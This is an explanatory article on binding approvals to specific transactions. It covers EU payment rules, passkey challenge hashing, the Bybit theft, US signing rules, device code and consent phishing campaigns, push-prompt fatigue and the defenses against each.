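The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen against tampering from when the code is created until it is used. Under Article 4, it may accept each code only once, and it must block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures.

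Suppose the customer orders a €480 payment to the electrician. The bank creates the code 493817, stores it with the amount and the electrician's account number, and texts all three to the customer. If the code comes back with an order for €4,800, the bank refuses it because the amounts differ. The EBA confirms that the rules don't require a particular technical solution and that the code need not be computed on the payer's device, so linking the code to the payment in the bank's own records can be enough.

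Tying an approval to one transaction doesn't help if a thief has logged in as the customer and started a payment to himself. The bank then sends her a code for that payment, and he needs her to type it into his fake page. She can catch the fraud only by reading the message, which gives his account and the amount.

Article 5 has special rules for card holds and batch payments. When a hotel or car rental firm blocks a sum on a card because the final bill is unknown, the code must be specific to the blocked sum. When a company approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. The batch rule does not cover how the total is divided. If a company pays three suppliers €10,000 in one batch, malware could move €2,000 from one supplier's payment to another's without changing the total or the list of payees. A bank can prevent this by binding the approval to every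 line of the batch.

### What the fraud figures show

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EBA collect fraud reports from payment providers across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud in 2024 at €4.2 billion, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Payments with and without strong authentication compare as follows:

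| Type of payment, 2024 | Fraud rate without strong authentication, compared with the rate with it |
|---|---|
| Card, recipient's provider inside the EEA | Twice as high |
| Card, recipient's provider outside the EEA | Three times as high by value, four times by number of payments |
| Credit transfer | Lower |

The credit transfer result reflects which payments skip the check. Banks mostly exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts and company payments over secure corporate systems, which fraudsters have little chance of exploiting. They apply strong authentication to larger and riskier transfers, so a higher fraud rate among them does not show that the check causes fraud or fails to stop it.

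The same kind of selection affects the card figures, but its direction is harder to judge. The group without strong authentication includes payments that a provider had already scored as low-risk, which should make the group look safer. It also includes payments that merchants start themselves and payments that providers filed under "other", both of which have high fraud rates. The EBA and ECB warn of incomplete and misclassified reports too. The card figures are good evidence that strong authentication helps, but "twice as high" doesn't measure how much fraud it prevents, and the figures don't separate the effect of dynamic linking from that of the second factor.

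In 2024, fraudsters altered a customer's genuine payment order in only 1–2% of credit transfer fraud by value (about €25–50 million of €2.5 billion). They manipulated the customer into making the payment in 74% (about €1.85 billion), up from 65% the year before. The small share of altered orders is what one would expect if dynamic linking works, but it could also mean that criminals find it easier to persuade a customer than to infect her computer. The data series starts in 2022, two years after strong authentication became a requirement, so it can't show how fraud changed when the requirement took effect.

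Dynamic linking can't protect a customer when a caller convinces her that her savings are in danger and she approves a payment to the wrong person. Customers bore about 85% of credit transfer fraud losses in 2024, which the EBA (2025) attributes mainly to such scams. The European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, reports that criminals increasingly exploit legitimate authentication, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*.

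Since October 2025, payment providers have had to check before each payment whether the payee's name matches the account number. This makes the details on the approval screen more useful, because few people can recognise an account number. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud*, an expert opinion article, calls the check highly effective against mistakes but weaker against organised fraud, since criminals can use accounts whose names pass it.

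### Binding a payment to a passkey signature

A code in a text message leaves the proof in the bank's records. A passkey can instead sign the payment details, which gives the bank evidence that others can check. Suppose the bank writes the electrician's payment as this record, with the random number shortened:

```
{"amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR","nonce":"5b0e...",
 "payee":"DE89370400440532013000"}
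```

The bank needs a canonical form, meaning rules that allow exactly one way to write each payment. Without one, a computer would treat `480`, `480.0` and `480.00` as different payments, although the amounts are equal. Ambiguity can also lead two programs to read different amounts from the same record. `4.800` means four thousand eight hundred in Germany and four point eight in Britain, and if a record contains two amounts, one program may read the first and another the last. The rules should therefore fix the order of the fields, the spacing and the number of decimals, and reject duplicate fields. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an internet specification for the text format used here, fixes the order and spacing, but the bank still has to decide how to write amounts.

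The bank computes the SHA-256 hash of the record, a 32-byte value that works as a fingerprint of the text. Call it A. The bank sends A as the passkey challenge, in place of a purely random number. The record's nonce, a random number that the bank uses only once, keeps the challenge unpredictable and makes two otherwise identical payments produce different hashes. The calculation then runs as follows, where `||` joins two pieces of data:

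```
A           = SHA-256(payment record)
client data = type, challenge A, website's origin
signature   = Sign(private key,
                   authenticator data || SHA-256(client data))
```

The signature covers the payment through two hashes, since the client data contains A and the signed bytes contain a hash of the client data. When the response arrives, the bank takes these steps:

1. It rebuilds the record from the payment order that it is about to carry out, and hashes it.
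2. It compares the result with the challenge in the client data.
3. It makes the other checks of an ordinary passkey login, including the signature and the presence and verification bits.
4. It confirms that nobody has used this nonce and that the approval has not expired, then marks the nonce as used and releases the payment.

The last step has to be one indivisible operation. If the bank looks up the nonce and pays before marking it as used, two copies of the response arriving at the same moment could both pass.

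If malware changes the order to €4,800 after the customer has approved €480, the bank rebuilds the record with `"4800.00"` and gets a very different hash, B, because changing even one character changes about half of a SHA-256 hash's 256 bits on average. The challenge in the response is still A, so the bank refuses the payment. To get the changed payment accepted, an attacker would have to find one with the hash A, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Even an attacker who could choose both payments would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a matching pair, and neither attack is feasible.

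| What the attacker does | What the bank finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the order to €4,800 after the approval | Its own hash is B, but the challenge is A | Refused |
| Also replaces A with B in the client data | The challenge matches, but the signature doesn't | Refused |
| Sends the genuine response again | It has already used the nonce | Refused |
| Changes the order to €4,800 before the bank creates the record | Everything matches, because the customer signed B | Paid |

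A random challenge would protect against the first three attacks equally well if the bank recorded which payment it belongs to. Putting the hash in the challenge helps if the customer later denies the payment, because an auditor who has the record, the client data, the authenticator data, the signature and the public key can check every step without trusting the bank's database. This evidence shows that her authenticator signed a hash of the record for €4,800, but not which amount was on her screen.

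### What you see is what you sign

The attack in the last row of the table succeeds because the customer never sees the record. Her authenticator receives only a hash, and malware on her computer controls what the web page displays. Engineers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". It requires a trusted display, a screen whose content the party asking for approval cannot alter or imitate. The device must also sign the text it displays, because a device that instead signs a separate hash supplied by the computer has the same weakness.

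Some banks tie an approval to one transaction with a small card reader that has its own screen and no internet connection. With some models, the customer inserts her bank card, enters her PIN and types the payee's account number and the amount, and the card computes a code from them. Other models scan a pattern from the bank's web page and display the amount and account number for her to confirm. She should compare the reader's screen with the payee's invoice, since malware may have altered the web page. This check doesn't catch a false account number on the invoice itself.

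A phone can do the same job for a payment a customer starts on a laptop, since an attacker would have to control both devices. If she pays and approves on the same phone, the attacker needs to control only that phone. For such devices, the European Commission requires banks to separate the authentication software from the rest of the phone, detect alterations to the phone or the app, and limit the consequences of any alteration.

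W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* describes a browser feature of the same name that aims to produce cryptographic evidence that the user has confirmed the transaction details. A shop's page passes the payee, the amount and the payment card to the browser, which displays them in its own dialog. When the customer confirms with her passkey, the browser writes the details into the client data, so the signature covers them.

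cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a 2025 presentation by a Swiss security company, lists what ordinary passkeys lack for payments. They have no standard fields for the amount and payee, and a criminal might pass off a payment approval as a login, or a login as a payment approval. Secure Payment Confirmation adds the fields and marks the response as a payment. The shop can also request the approval even though the passkey belongs to the customer's bank, and the browser can add a key that stays on that device.

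A malicious script in the shop's page can't redraw the browser's dialog, but malware that controls the browser can. An earlier draft, W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2023), accepts this risk, arguing that banks already trust browsers enough for payments. Some banks object that an attacker might interfere between the browser and the authenticator, according to March 2026 minutes of W3C's payments group (W3C, 2026). The group was discussing approvals with a separate authenticator, such as a bank card. In that arrangement, the browser keeps the payment details, and the authenticator can't display them because it has no place to put them.

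Work on the standard has also been slow. W3C (2023) announced in June 2023 that the feature set was stable enough for Candidate Recommendation, a late stage before a finished standard. According to W3C (2026), the draft published on 2 July 2026 was still at that stage.

Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018, came closest to a trusted display on an ordinary phone. An app supplied a short text, such as "Pay €480 to your electrician?", and a one-time number from the bank. A protected part of the phone, separate from Android, took over the screen and displayed the text. When the user confirmed with a physical button, the protected part signed the text and the number with a key reserved for this purpose. Malware in Android could neither change the text on the screen nor press the button. The bank still had to check that the signed text matched the payment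 it was about to make. Few phones supported the feature, and Google has since withdrawn it.

In 2026, Yubico released a developer preview of an extension that lets a security key sign arbitrary data, according to Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys*. The extension uses a signing key separate from the login key. Yubico suggests requiring a touch on the security key before an automated workflow can change a production database.

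Only software that understands the passkey format can check an ordinary passkey signature. With Yubico's signing extension, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, anyone with the public key can check a signed contract or software release with standard tools. The key requires one touch per signature, so a single touch can't cover several documents unless they share one hash. Yubico warns developers not to use the preview in production, because the extension and its algorithm will change.

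The extension makes signatures easier to verify but does not give the key a screen. The computer usually hashes the document and sends only the hash, so the person touching the key must trust the computer that displayed the document. The signed bytes no longer include the website's origin or the presence and verification bits. Anyone who checks only the document and the signature must learn some other way that this key always requires a touch, for example from attestation when the user registered it.

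| Method | What displays the operation | What can still deceive the user |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey with the payment's hash as the challenge | The web page | A malicious script in the page, or malware |
| Bank reader with a screen | The reader | A false invoice or a persuasive caller |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The browser | Malware that controls the browser |
| Android Protected Confirmation (withdrawn) | A protected part of the phone | A false invoice or a persuasive caller |
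| Signing extension on a key without a screen | The computer | Malware, or an altered application |

The card reader offers the best protection of the methods still available for a large payment, because the malware cannot reach the device to alter it. Few customers would fetch a reader for a €20 purchase, so a browser dialog is a reasonable compromise there.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several authorised people to approve each transfer with their own keys. That day, they approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet.

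The signers used a web interface from Safe, which makes software for shared wallets. Investigators hired by Bybit found that attackers had planted malicious code in that interface. Safe said the attackers got in by compromising the computer of one of its developers. The interface displayed the routine transfer but sent the signers' keys a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. They then emptied it.

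The investigators worked for Bybit and found no sign that its systems had been compromised, which suited their client. But Safe agrees with their main finding, that the fault lay in the interface.

The signatures were valid and cryptographically bound to one exact transaction, so any later change would have voided them. The attack matches the last row of the table of attacks on the €480 payment, where the attacker changes the operation before anybody signs it. A fresh login or a stronger authentication factor would not have helped, because the right people were present and meant to approve a transfer.

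Requiring several signers gave less protection than it appeared to, because they all relied on the same interface. Suppose three signers each have an independent display and a 50% chance of noticing a wrong transaction. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three read the same false display and check nothing else, the chance is zero. A company can restore some independence by having one signer decode the transaction on a separate computer with different software and compare the hash with the one on the signing device. To avoid depending on anyone reading the screen correctly, it can also configure the wallet to reject unusual operations, such as replacing the wallet's own program, unless they go through a slower procedure.

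### Two US rules on signing

Two US regulations outside payments tie a person to an act, but they require different amounts of proof per signature. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, in part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic signatures on records its rules require, such as a drug factory's production records, in part 11 of the same title.

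Under the DEA rule, the prescribing software displays the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions for use and the prescriber's details. The doctor marks each prescription as ready to sign, then authenticates with two of three factors: a password or PIN, a biometric, and a separate physical device. The details stay on the screen while she authenticates, along with a statement that completing this step is a legal signature. If anyone changes the required details after she marks a prescription as ready, the software must make her review it again. She can sign several prescriptions with one authentication, but only for a single patient.

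Section 11.200 of the FDA rule requires a signature without biometrics to use at least two components, such as a user ID and a password. When someone signs several times in one continuous period of access, only the first signature needs both components. Each later one needs at least one component that only the signer can use, in practice usually the password. If the signer leaves the system and comes back, the next signature needs both again. Other sections of part 11 require the signed record to include the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. They also require the signature to be linked to its record so that no one can copy it to another record by ordinary means.

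| | DEA, controlled-substance prescriptions | FDA, series of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for the first signature | Two factors | Two components, which can be a user ID and a password |
| Proof for later signatures | Two factors again, for each new patient | One component, while access is continuous |
| What one act of signing can cover | Several prescriptions for one patient | One record or a group, depending on the system |
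| Display before signing | Listed details must be on the screen | No equivalent list |

A supervisor who signs twelve factory records in one sitting enters her user ID and password for the first record and only her password for the other eleven. She still has to sign each record separately, whereas with sudo one password covers every command for the next few minutes. But if she walks away, a colleague who knows her password could sign the remaining records. A user ID is rarely secret, so by NIST's definition even the first signature uses only one factor.

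The DEA rule is the better model when one wrong approval can do serious harm. It lets a doctor approve a batch of prescriptions only if she can review them together, and it requires the details to stay on the screen while she authenticates. Its weakness is that the details appear on an ordinary computer. The second factor proves who the doctor is, but the prescribing software usually signs the prescription afterwards, so compromised software could display one drug and sign another. A doctor who signs with her own private key doesn't rely on the software's signature, but she still has to trust what it displays.

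Similar rules could protect administrators' commands and AI agents' tool calls if the approval record includes enough detail. For a database change, the record needs the exact command, the database it will run on, the account that will run it and an expiry time. If the command runs a script, the record also needs a hash of the script, because otherwise somebody could change the script after the approval without changing the command.

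## Approvals given on a second device, and how they are phished

Binding an approval to one transaction establishes what a person is approving. In a decoupled flow, she completes a login or approval on one device, usually her phone, and a different device gets the resulting access, so it also matters which device that is.

Decoupled flows let a user approve a login on a second device when the first is poorly suited to entering a password. A television has no keyboard for typing a long password, and a command-line tool on a rented server has no browser to show a login page. On a shared computer, an employee may prefer to approve a prompt on her own phone so that her password never passes through the machine.

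These flows share a weakness, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) addressed in its 2026 guidance, *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, by Kasselman, Fett and Skokan. The two devices usually have no direct connection, so the login server can't tell whether the device asking for access is in front of the person approving it. Her phone doesn't show this either, so she has to work out from the circumstances where the code or prompt came from.

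Kasselman and colleagues give the example of a bike-sharing scheme in which a customer scans the QR code on a bicycle and pays on her phone to unlock it. A thief copies the code from one bicycle and sticks it onto another at the far end of the rack. When a customer scans the sticker and pays, her approval unlocks the first bicycle and the thief rides away on it, even though she logged in correctly and paid the right company.

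### The device authorization grant, step by step

The best-known decoupled flow for devices without a keyboard or browser is the device authorization grant, also called the device code flow. Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, made it an internet standard, RFC 8628. Suppose an employee wants to open her files on an interactive whiteboard in a meeting room. The whiteboard is the OAuth client, and it sends its identifier and the permission it wants to her employer's login server:

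```
POST /device_authorization HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example

client_id=whiteboard&scope=files
```

The server replies with two codes and an address:

```
{"device_code":"GmRhmhcxhwAz...",
 "user_code":"WDJB-MJHT",
 "verification_uri":"https://login.example/device",
 "expires_in":900,
 "interval":5}
```

The flow then continues as follows:

1. The whiteboard displays the address and the user code.
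2. The employee opens the address on her phone and logs in with her passkey.
3. She types the user code. The server looks up the request that belongs to it and asks her to approve or refuse.
4. Meanwhile, the whiteboard asks the server every five seconds whether she has decided, and sends the device code each time. This is called polling.
5. After she approves, the server answers the next poll with an access token, often together with a refresh token.

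Until then, the whiteboard receives one of these answers:

| Answer | Meaning | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | She has not finished | Waits at least the set interval and asks again |
| `slow_down` | The device is asking too often | Adds five seconds to the interval |
| `access_denied` | She refused | Stops |
| `expired_token` | The codes have expired | Stops, and may start again with new codes |

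The phone never contacts the whiteboard, because the user carries the code from one to the other. The whiteboard only needs to be able to send requests to the internet, so the flow works on almost any device.

The user code has to be short because it identifies the request to the person. The device code, which the whiteboard uses to collect the token and never displays, can be long. A colleague who photographs the screen learns only the user code and can't use it to collect her token. He could, however, enter it before she does and connect the whiteboard to his own account, and she might then save her work in his account.

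A server also has to prevent people from guessing user codes. An eight-character code drawn from a set of 20 letters has 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, possible values. Denniss and colleagues calculate that a server would have to limit guesses to five during the code's lifetime to keep the chance of success at about one in four billion. The suggested set leaves out vowels so that codes don't accidentally spell words.

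### Why the victim's passkey doesn't help

In device code phishing, the attacker's program requests codes from the login server, and the attacker sends the user code to the victim with a false explanation, such as that it is the ID for an online meeting. The victim opens the genuine login page, enters the code and approves the request. The attacker's program then collects the token.

The victim is on the genuine site, so the check that protects passkeys from fake pages passes, and her authenticator signs a valid response. The signature does not cover the device waiting for the token, because that device takes no part in the passkey exchange. A stronger login method verifies the user's identity more reliably but does not verify that device.

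A step-up check may fail in the same way. If the login server puts the usual claims in tokens from this flow, the attacker's token will contain a login time a few seconds old and the label for a security-key login. An API that requires a security-key login in the last 600 seconds would accept it. A victim who is already logged in may only have to enter the code and confirm. Requiring another login on the verification page wouldn't stop the attack either, since she would log in again.

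The server can't reliably distinguish an attacker's program from a legitimate app. Anyone who owns a device can reverse-engineer it and extract the credentials its software uses, so Denniss and colleagues advise treating that software as open to impersonation. The verification page may therefore display the name of a legitimate app while the attacker's computer waits for the token.

The standard calls this attack remote phishing. It recommends that the server tell the user she is authorizing a device and ask her to confirm that she has the device with her. A user who reads the prompt carefully could stop the attack, but if the attacker has told her that the code is part of joining a meeting, she has a reason to click through.

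### Device code phishing from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (13 February 2025) described a group, temporarily named Storm-2372 by Microsoft, that had used device code phishing since August 2024. Its targets included governments, non-governmental organisations and companies in defence, telecommunications, health and energy, in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. The attackers posed as a prominent person on WhatsApp, Signal or Microsoft Teams, gained the target's trust, and then sent an online meeting invitation that gave the user code as the meeting ID.

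After gaining access, the attackers searched the victim's mail for words such as "password" and "secret" and used the account to send more phishing messages to colleagues. Microsoft said it had found no vulnerability in its own code, which is consistent with the method because every component worked as designed. The company did not say how many accounts or organisations the attackers had reached, according to CyberScoop's *Threat researchers spot 'device code' phishing attacks targeting Microsoft accounts*.

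Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that Storm-2372 served Russian interests. In an update on 31 July 2026, it classified the group as part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

EvilTokens, launched in February 2026, rented the method to criminals as a service. It cost $1,500 to join and $500 for each further payment period, and included an AI chatbot that searched victims' mail for invoices and people who could approve payments. Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that the service compromised inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes it as one of the top services of its kind. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites in September 2026, and British police arrested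 two men on 11 September. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft called the men alleged operators and that police had released them on bail.

The attacks continued after the takedown. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Huntress found that attackers had used device code phishing to register 468 of their own devices in companies' Microsoft accounts. Another phishing kit, MadApe, appeared in August. Its pages existed in at least nine languages and never asked for a password, according to Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (2026).

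| Campaign | When | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2372 | From August 2024 | No count published |
| EvilTokens | February to September 2026 | More than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations |
| MadApe | From August 2026 | 97 web domains in use, no count of victims |
| Rogue devices found by Huntress | November 2026 | 326 users at 305 organisations |

These counts come from companies that see different parts of the problem, so they aren't comparable. Huntress can count only what it observes, so the November total is probably too low. The figures still show that the method has spread from a state-linked group to ordinary criminals within about two years.

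Device code phishing can look like an ordinary meeting booking. *How attackers turned a Teams meeting booking into a device code phishing* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Huntress case in which an employee of a construction company received an email that seemed to come from an executive at another firm, and followed a link to what looked like a page for booking a call. The page displayed the user code as a "Booking Reference". After the employee approved the login on Microsoft's real page, the fake page moved on to a working calendar. The attackers had a valid session before Huntress noticed.

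### Why a password reset doesn't end the access

The attacker gets tokens without ever learning the victim's password, and some of these tokens keep working after she changes it, which is often her first reaction. In the November campaign, the attackers used their tokens to register a device, and Microsoft's login service then issued that device a long-lived credential for single sign-on. This credential also satisfied rules that let in only registered devices. Huntress found that resetting the password did not remove the access and that the company also had to delete the device.

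Registering a device, like adding an SSH key on GitHub, is therefore one of the operations that most needs a step-up check. The check has to require a new login on the device being registered. If the service accepts the login that the victim completed a minute earlier, the attacker passes the check without doing anything. Huntress also recommends limiting who can register devices and how many each person can add.

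Revoking the user's sessions cancels her refresh tokens, which stops the attacker from obtaining new access tokens. Microsoft says the access tokens he already has may still work for up to an hour. Because attackers use that hour, it recommends temporarily disabling the account, even though this interrupts the user's work.

Automatic detection helps but misses many cases. Of the organisations with a rogue device, only 36 had Microsoft's Defender security software connected to Huntress. Defender raised an incident for 25 of the 47 victims in these organisations (53%). Huntress also found that the attackers logged in through home broadband connections and used no IP address against more than two victims, so a risk score that relies on IP reputation has little data to use.

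### Consent phishing and the Salesforce intrusions

Consent phishing persuades a user to give a malicious app access to her account. The attacker registers an app with the login server under an innocent name, such as "Invoice Viewer", and sends the victim a link. The link opens the genuine login server, which authenticates her and displays the app's name and the permissions it requests, such as reading her mail. If she accepts, the server issues tokens to the app. As with device code phishing, she doesn't give away her password, and a passkey doesn't protect her because she logs in to the genuine site. Unlike device code phishing, the attack needs no second device, and she approves the attacker's own app by name.

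At many services, the apps a user has approved stay connected after she changes her password. To remove a malicious app, she or an administrator has to find it in the list of approved apps and revoke its access.

Google's threat researchers reported in June 2025 that a group they call UNC6040 was using device codes and malicious apps against companies that keep customer records in Salesforce. The attackers phoned employees, posed as IT support, and had them enter a code on Salesforce's genuine page for connecting apps. Entering the code connected an attacker-controlled version of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for exporting records in bulk. The attackers could then export records that the employee had access to.

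In August, Google added that the group had also got into one of Google's own Salesforce databases in June. The database held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Salesforce said that the callers had deceived its customers' employees and that no flaw in its platform had let them in.

A second wave in August 2025 needed no phone call. According to Google, a different group used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product made by Salesloft, to export data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August. A better approval prompt would not have protected these companies, because they had approved Drift for a legitimate purpose before the tokens were stolen. Salesforce and Salesloft cut off the app by revoking its tokens.

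An administrator can prevent most consent phishing by deciding which apps employees may connect. Microsoft's Entra ID has such a setting, and in September 2025 Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting apps that their administrator had not installed. The administrator then has to assess each request, and an attacker may try to deceive the administrator instead of the user. The restriction also doesn't stop an attacker who steals an approved app's tokens.

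### Push prompts and number matching

With push approval, a service sends a prompt to the user's phone, and she taps "Approve" or "Deny" instead of copying a code. One standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which a program gives the login server an identifier for the user, such as her email address, and the server contacts her phone.

An attacker who can trigger the prompt can do so as often as the service allows. Many services send a prompt only after a correct password, but if a service requires just an identifier, anyone who can guess one can trigger prompts. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly tries to log in to an administration site at night until the administrator, woken by her phone, accidentally approves a request while trying to stop the notifications.

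Uber reported a similar case in September 2022. An attacker had a contractor's password, which Uber thought he had probably bought after malware infected the contractor's personal device. He repeatedly tried to log in, and the contractor received a prompt each time. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, and the attacker got in.

A limit on the number of prompts per user stops an attacker from sending one person repeated prompts through the night, but an attacker with a list of a bank's customers can still trigger one transaction request for each. If he reaches 100,000 customers and one in 1,000 approves without thinking, he gets 100 approvals. The bank would also have to limit how many requests it accepts from one source.

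Number matching makes a blind approval much harder. The login page displays a number, usually of two digits, and the user has to type it into the app on her phone. If an attacker is logging in, the number is on his screen, so she can't approve the request just to make the prompts stop. A random two-digit guess would be right about once in 100 tries. Microsoft made number matching standard for push prompts in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

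Number matching relies on the user to copy a number from the login page to her phone, so it protects her only if an attacker can't communicate with her. A caller claiming to be from the IT department can read her the number on his own screen and ask her to type it, perhaps to "cancel" a suspicious login. A fake login page can instead display the number from the attacker's real login attempt. In both cases, the phone records that she entered the right number.

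Kasselman and colleagues also describe a check that works in the opposite direction, in which the server sends a one-time code to the phone and the user types it on the computer where she started the request. A user who didn't start a request has nowhere to enter the code, but here, too, a caller can ask her to read it out. In one of their examples, an attacker who has the user's password for a design program triggers the code, then phones her as the program's "support desk" to ask for it.

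Callers can use several prompts to build trust. In another example, a supposed bank employee warns a customer about fraudulent payments, triggers several approval prompts, and lets her refuse them all. He then tells her to move her money to a new account for safety. She approves the prompt for this transfer because it looks like part of the rescue. According to SC Media's *Microsoft warns of cloud storage attacks, financial fraud scams targeting customers*, attackers have since May 2026 phoned or messaged employees on their personal phones and asked them to update a passkey or other login method. They then sent the employees to a fake login page or walked them through a device code login, and registered their own authenticator.

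A service can reduce unsolicited prompts by requiring a phishing-resistant login on the computer before it sends anything to the phone. Kasselman and colleagues call this "authenticate then initiate". For example, a bank would send a payment prompt only after the customer had logged in on her laptop with a passkey and ordered a large transfer. A thief with just her password or email address could not trigger the prompt. The method suits step-up authentication well, since the user is already logged in when the service asks for further approval. It doesn't suit televisions, which may not support passkey login.

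### Codes that move a session

Some services let a logged-in user move her session to another device. For example, an employee who is logged in to an application on her computer can display a QR code, scan it with her phone, and be logged in on the phone without authenticating again. Here the approval comes first, and the code itself grants access.

The attacker therefore needs a picture of the code. He may write to employees posing as the company's IT provider, say he is investigating a performance problem, and ask for a screenshot. Requiring a strong login before the service displays the code doesn't help, because the employee is logged in and requested the code herself. Kasselman and colleagues recommend further measures for this case. The most useful of these is checking that the two devices are close together, because the attacker who receives the screenshot is usually somewhere else.

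### Checking that the two devices are close together

If the server could confirm that both devices are in the same place, an attacker in another city could not use an approval given on the victim's phone. The server can estimate each device's location from its IP address or satellite positioning, but neither is reliable. A television on the home Wi-Fi and a phone on a mobile network use different connections even in the same room, and near a border they may seem to be in different countries. An attacker can also choose a connection near the victim or report a false position, so location checks mainly stop careless attackers.

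Passkeys have a stronger check for logging in on a computer with a phone. Version 2.2 of the CTAP standard calls the method hybrid transport. The steps are as follows:

1. The computer displays a QR code, and the user scans it with the phone that holds her passkey.
2. The phone broadcasts an encrypted Bluetooth message with the data that the computer needs to find it.
3. The computer receives the message, which it can do only if the phone is within radio range.
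4. Both connect to a service on the internet and carry out the ordinary passkey exchange through it.

Suppose an attacker starts this login on his own computer and emails the QR code to an employee. When she scans it, her phone broadcasts the Bluetooth message in her office. His computer is in another city and never receives it, so the login fails even if the email completely convinced her.

The Bluetooth check shows that the devices are near each other, but it doesn't show that the user is using the right one. An attacker in the same café could be in range. The bicycle thief's sticker would probably also work against the check, because both bicycles are in the same rack, although Kasselman and colleagues list that case among the attacks the check makes much less likely.

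Logging in with a passkey from a second device requires Bluetooth and an internet connection on both devices. The device being logged in to must also support passkeys, which an old printer does not. A television with a capable browser could use this login instead of the device code flow, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend doing so wherever the devices allow it.

### Which defence fits which flow

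A strong login method does not protect an account if the login server still accepts a weak one. An employee who uses a passkey for every login can still be vulnerable to device code phishing, because the attacker chooses which login flow to use. Microsoft therefore recommends blocking the device code flow wherever possible. Companies can do this in the same policy system that sets their other login rules.

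Companies often have a few legitimate uses for the flow, such as meeting-room screens. They can allow it only for those devices, or only from the office network, and block it for everyone else. Command-line tools on an ordinary laptop don't need it, because the laptop has a browser. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using any cross-device flow when both parts happen on the same device.

Short code lifetimes used to be more effective against phishing. Microsoft's device codes expire after 15 minutes. If an attacker emailed a code and the recipient opened the email at a random moment in the next eight hours, the code would still be valid about 3% of the time. Attackers responded by requesting the code only when the victim clicks the link, as Microsoft observed in a large campaign linked to EvilTokens, so the 15 minutes start when the victim is already on the page. Cutting the lifetime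 to one minute would hardly give legitimate users enough time to log in.

Showing the app and the location in the prompt gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. This only helps if the information is accurate, and the attacker controls part of it. On 14 February 2025, Microsoft reported that Storm-2372 had begun to request access in the name of one of Microsoft's own apps, so a prompt that named the app would have shown a familiar name. Kasselman and colleagues think better prompts and user training are worthwhile but not enough, because a well-designed attack can look the same as a genuine request even to a trained person. They also summarise a mathematical analysis of a related protocol, which found that a careful user can in theory prevent the attack.

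| Defence | Where it fits | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the flow by policy | Device codes | All device code logins to the accounts it covers | Exempted accounts, and attacks through other flows |
| Allowing only registered devices to start the flow | Device codes, push prompts | A stranger's computer posing as a whiteboard | A registered device that the attacker controls |
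| Administrator consent | Apps requesting access | Employees connecting unknown apps | A deceived administrator, or tokens stolen from an approved app |
| Short code lifetime | Device codes, QR codes | Codes sent in advance | Codes requested when the victim clicks |
| Displaying app and location | All of these flows | Requests that look wrong to an attentive user | A false app name or a nearby connection |
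| Number matching | Push prompts | Approvals given without thinking | A caller or fake page that passes on the number |
| Bluetooth proximity | Passkey on a phone, login on a computer | Attackers who are somewhere else | An attacker within range |

A streaming company can't block device codes, because its customers' televisions depend on them, but it can limit what the resulting tokens allow. If a television's token can play films but can't change the password, add a payment card or approve another device, an attacker who obtains one can do little more than watch films. An API can apply the same idea to step-up checks by refusing sensitive operations to any token that came from a device code, even if the login behind it was recent and strong.

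## Account recovery and the help desk

A step-up check works only if the user can still use her authenticator. People lose phones, break security keys and forget PINs, so every service needs a way for them to regain access and register a replacement. Account recovery opens the account without the authenticators that normally protect it, so an attacker has an easier way in if recovery is weaker than the step-up check.

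Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past an employee's security-key login and a 1 in 20 chance of persuading the help desk to reset it. If the attacker tries both and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.05), or about 5.01%, compared with 0.01% for the login alone.

| | Login succeeds | Reset succeeds | Chance against one employee | Chance of at least one success against 20 employees |
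|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01% | 5% | 5.01% | 64% |
| Login made ten times harder | 0.001% | 5% | 5.00% | 64% |
| Reset made ten times harder | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.51% | 10% |

Money spent on login security does almost nothing to protect account recovery through the help desk. The last column matters because an attacker who wants to get into a company can choose which employee to impersonate and can call again to try a different agent.

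### A reset at the help desk, step by step

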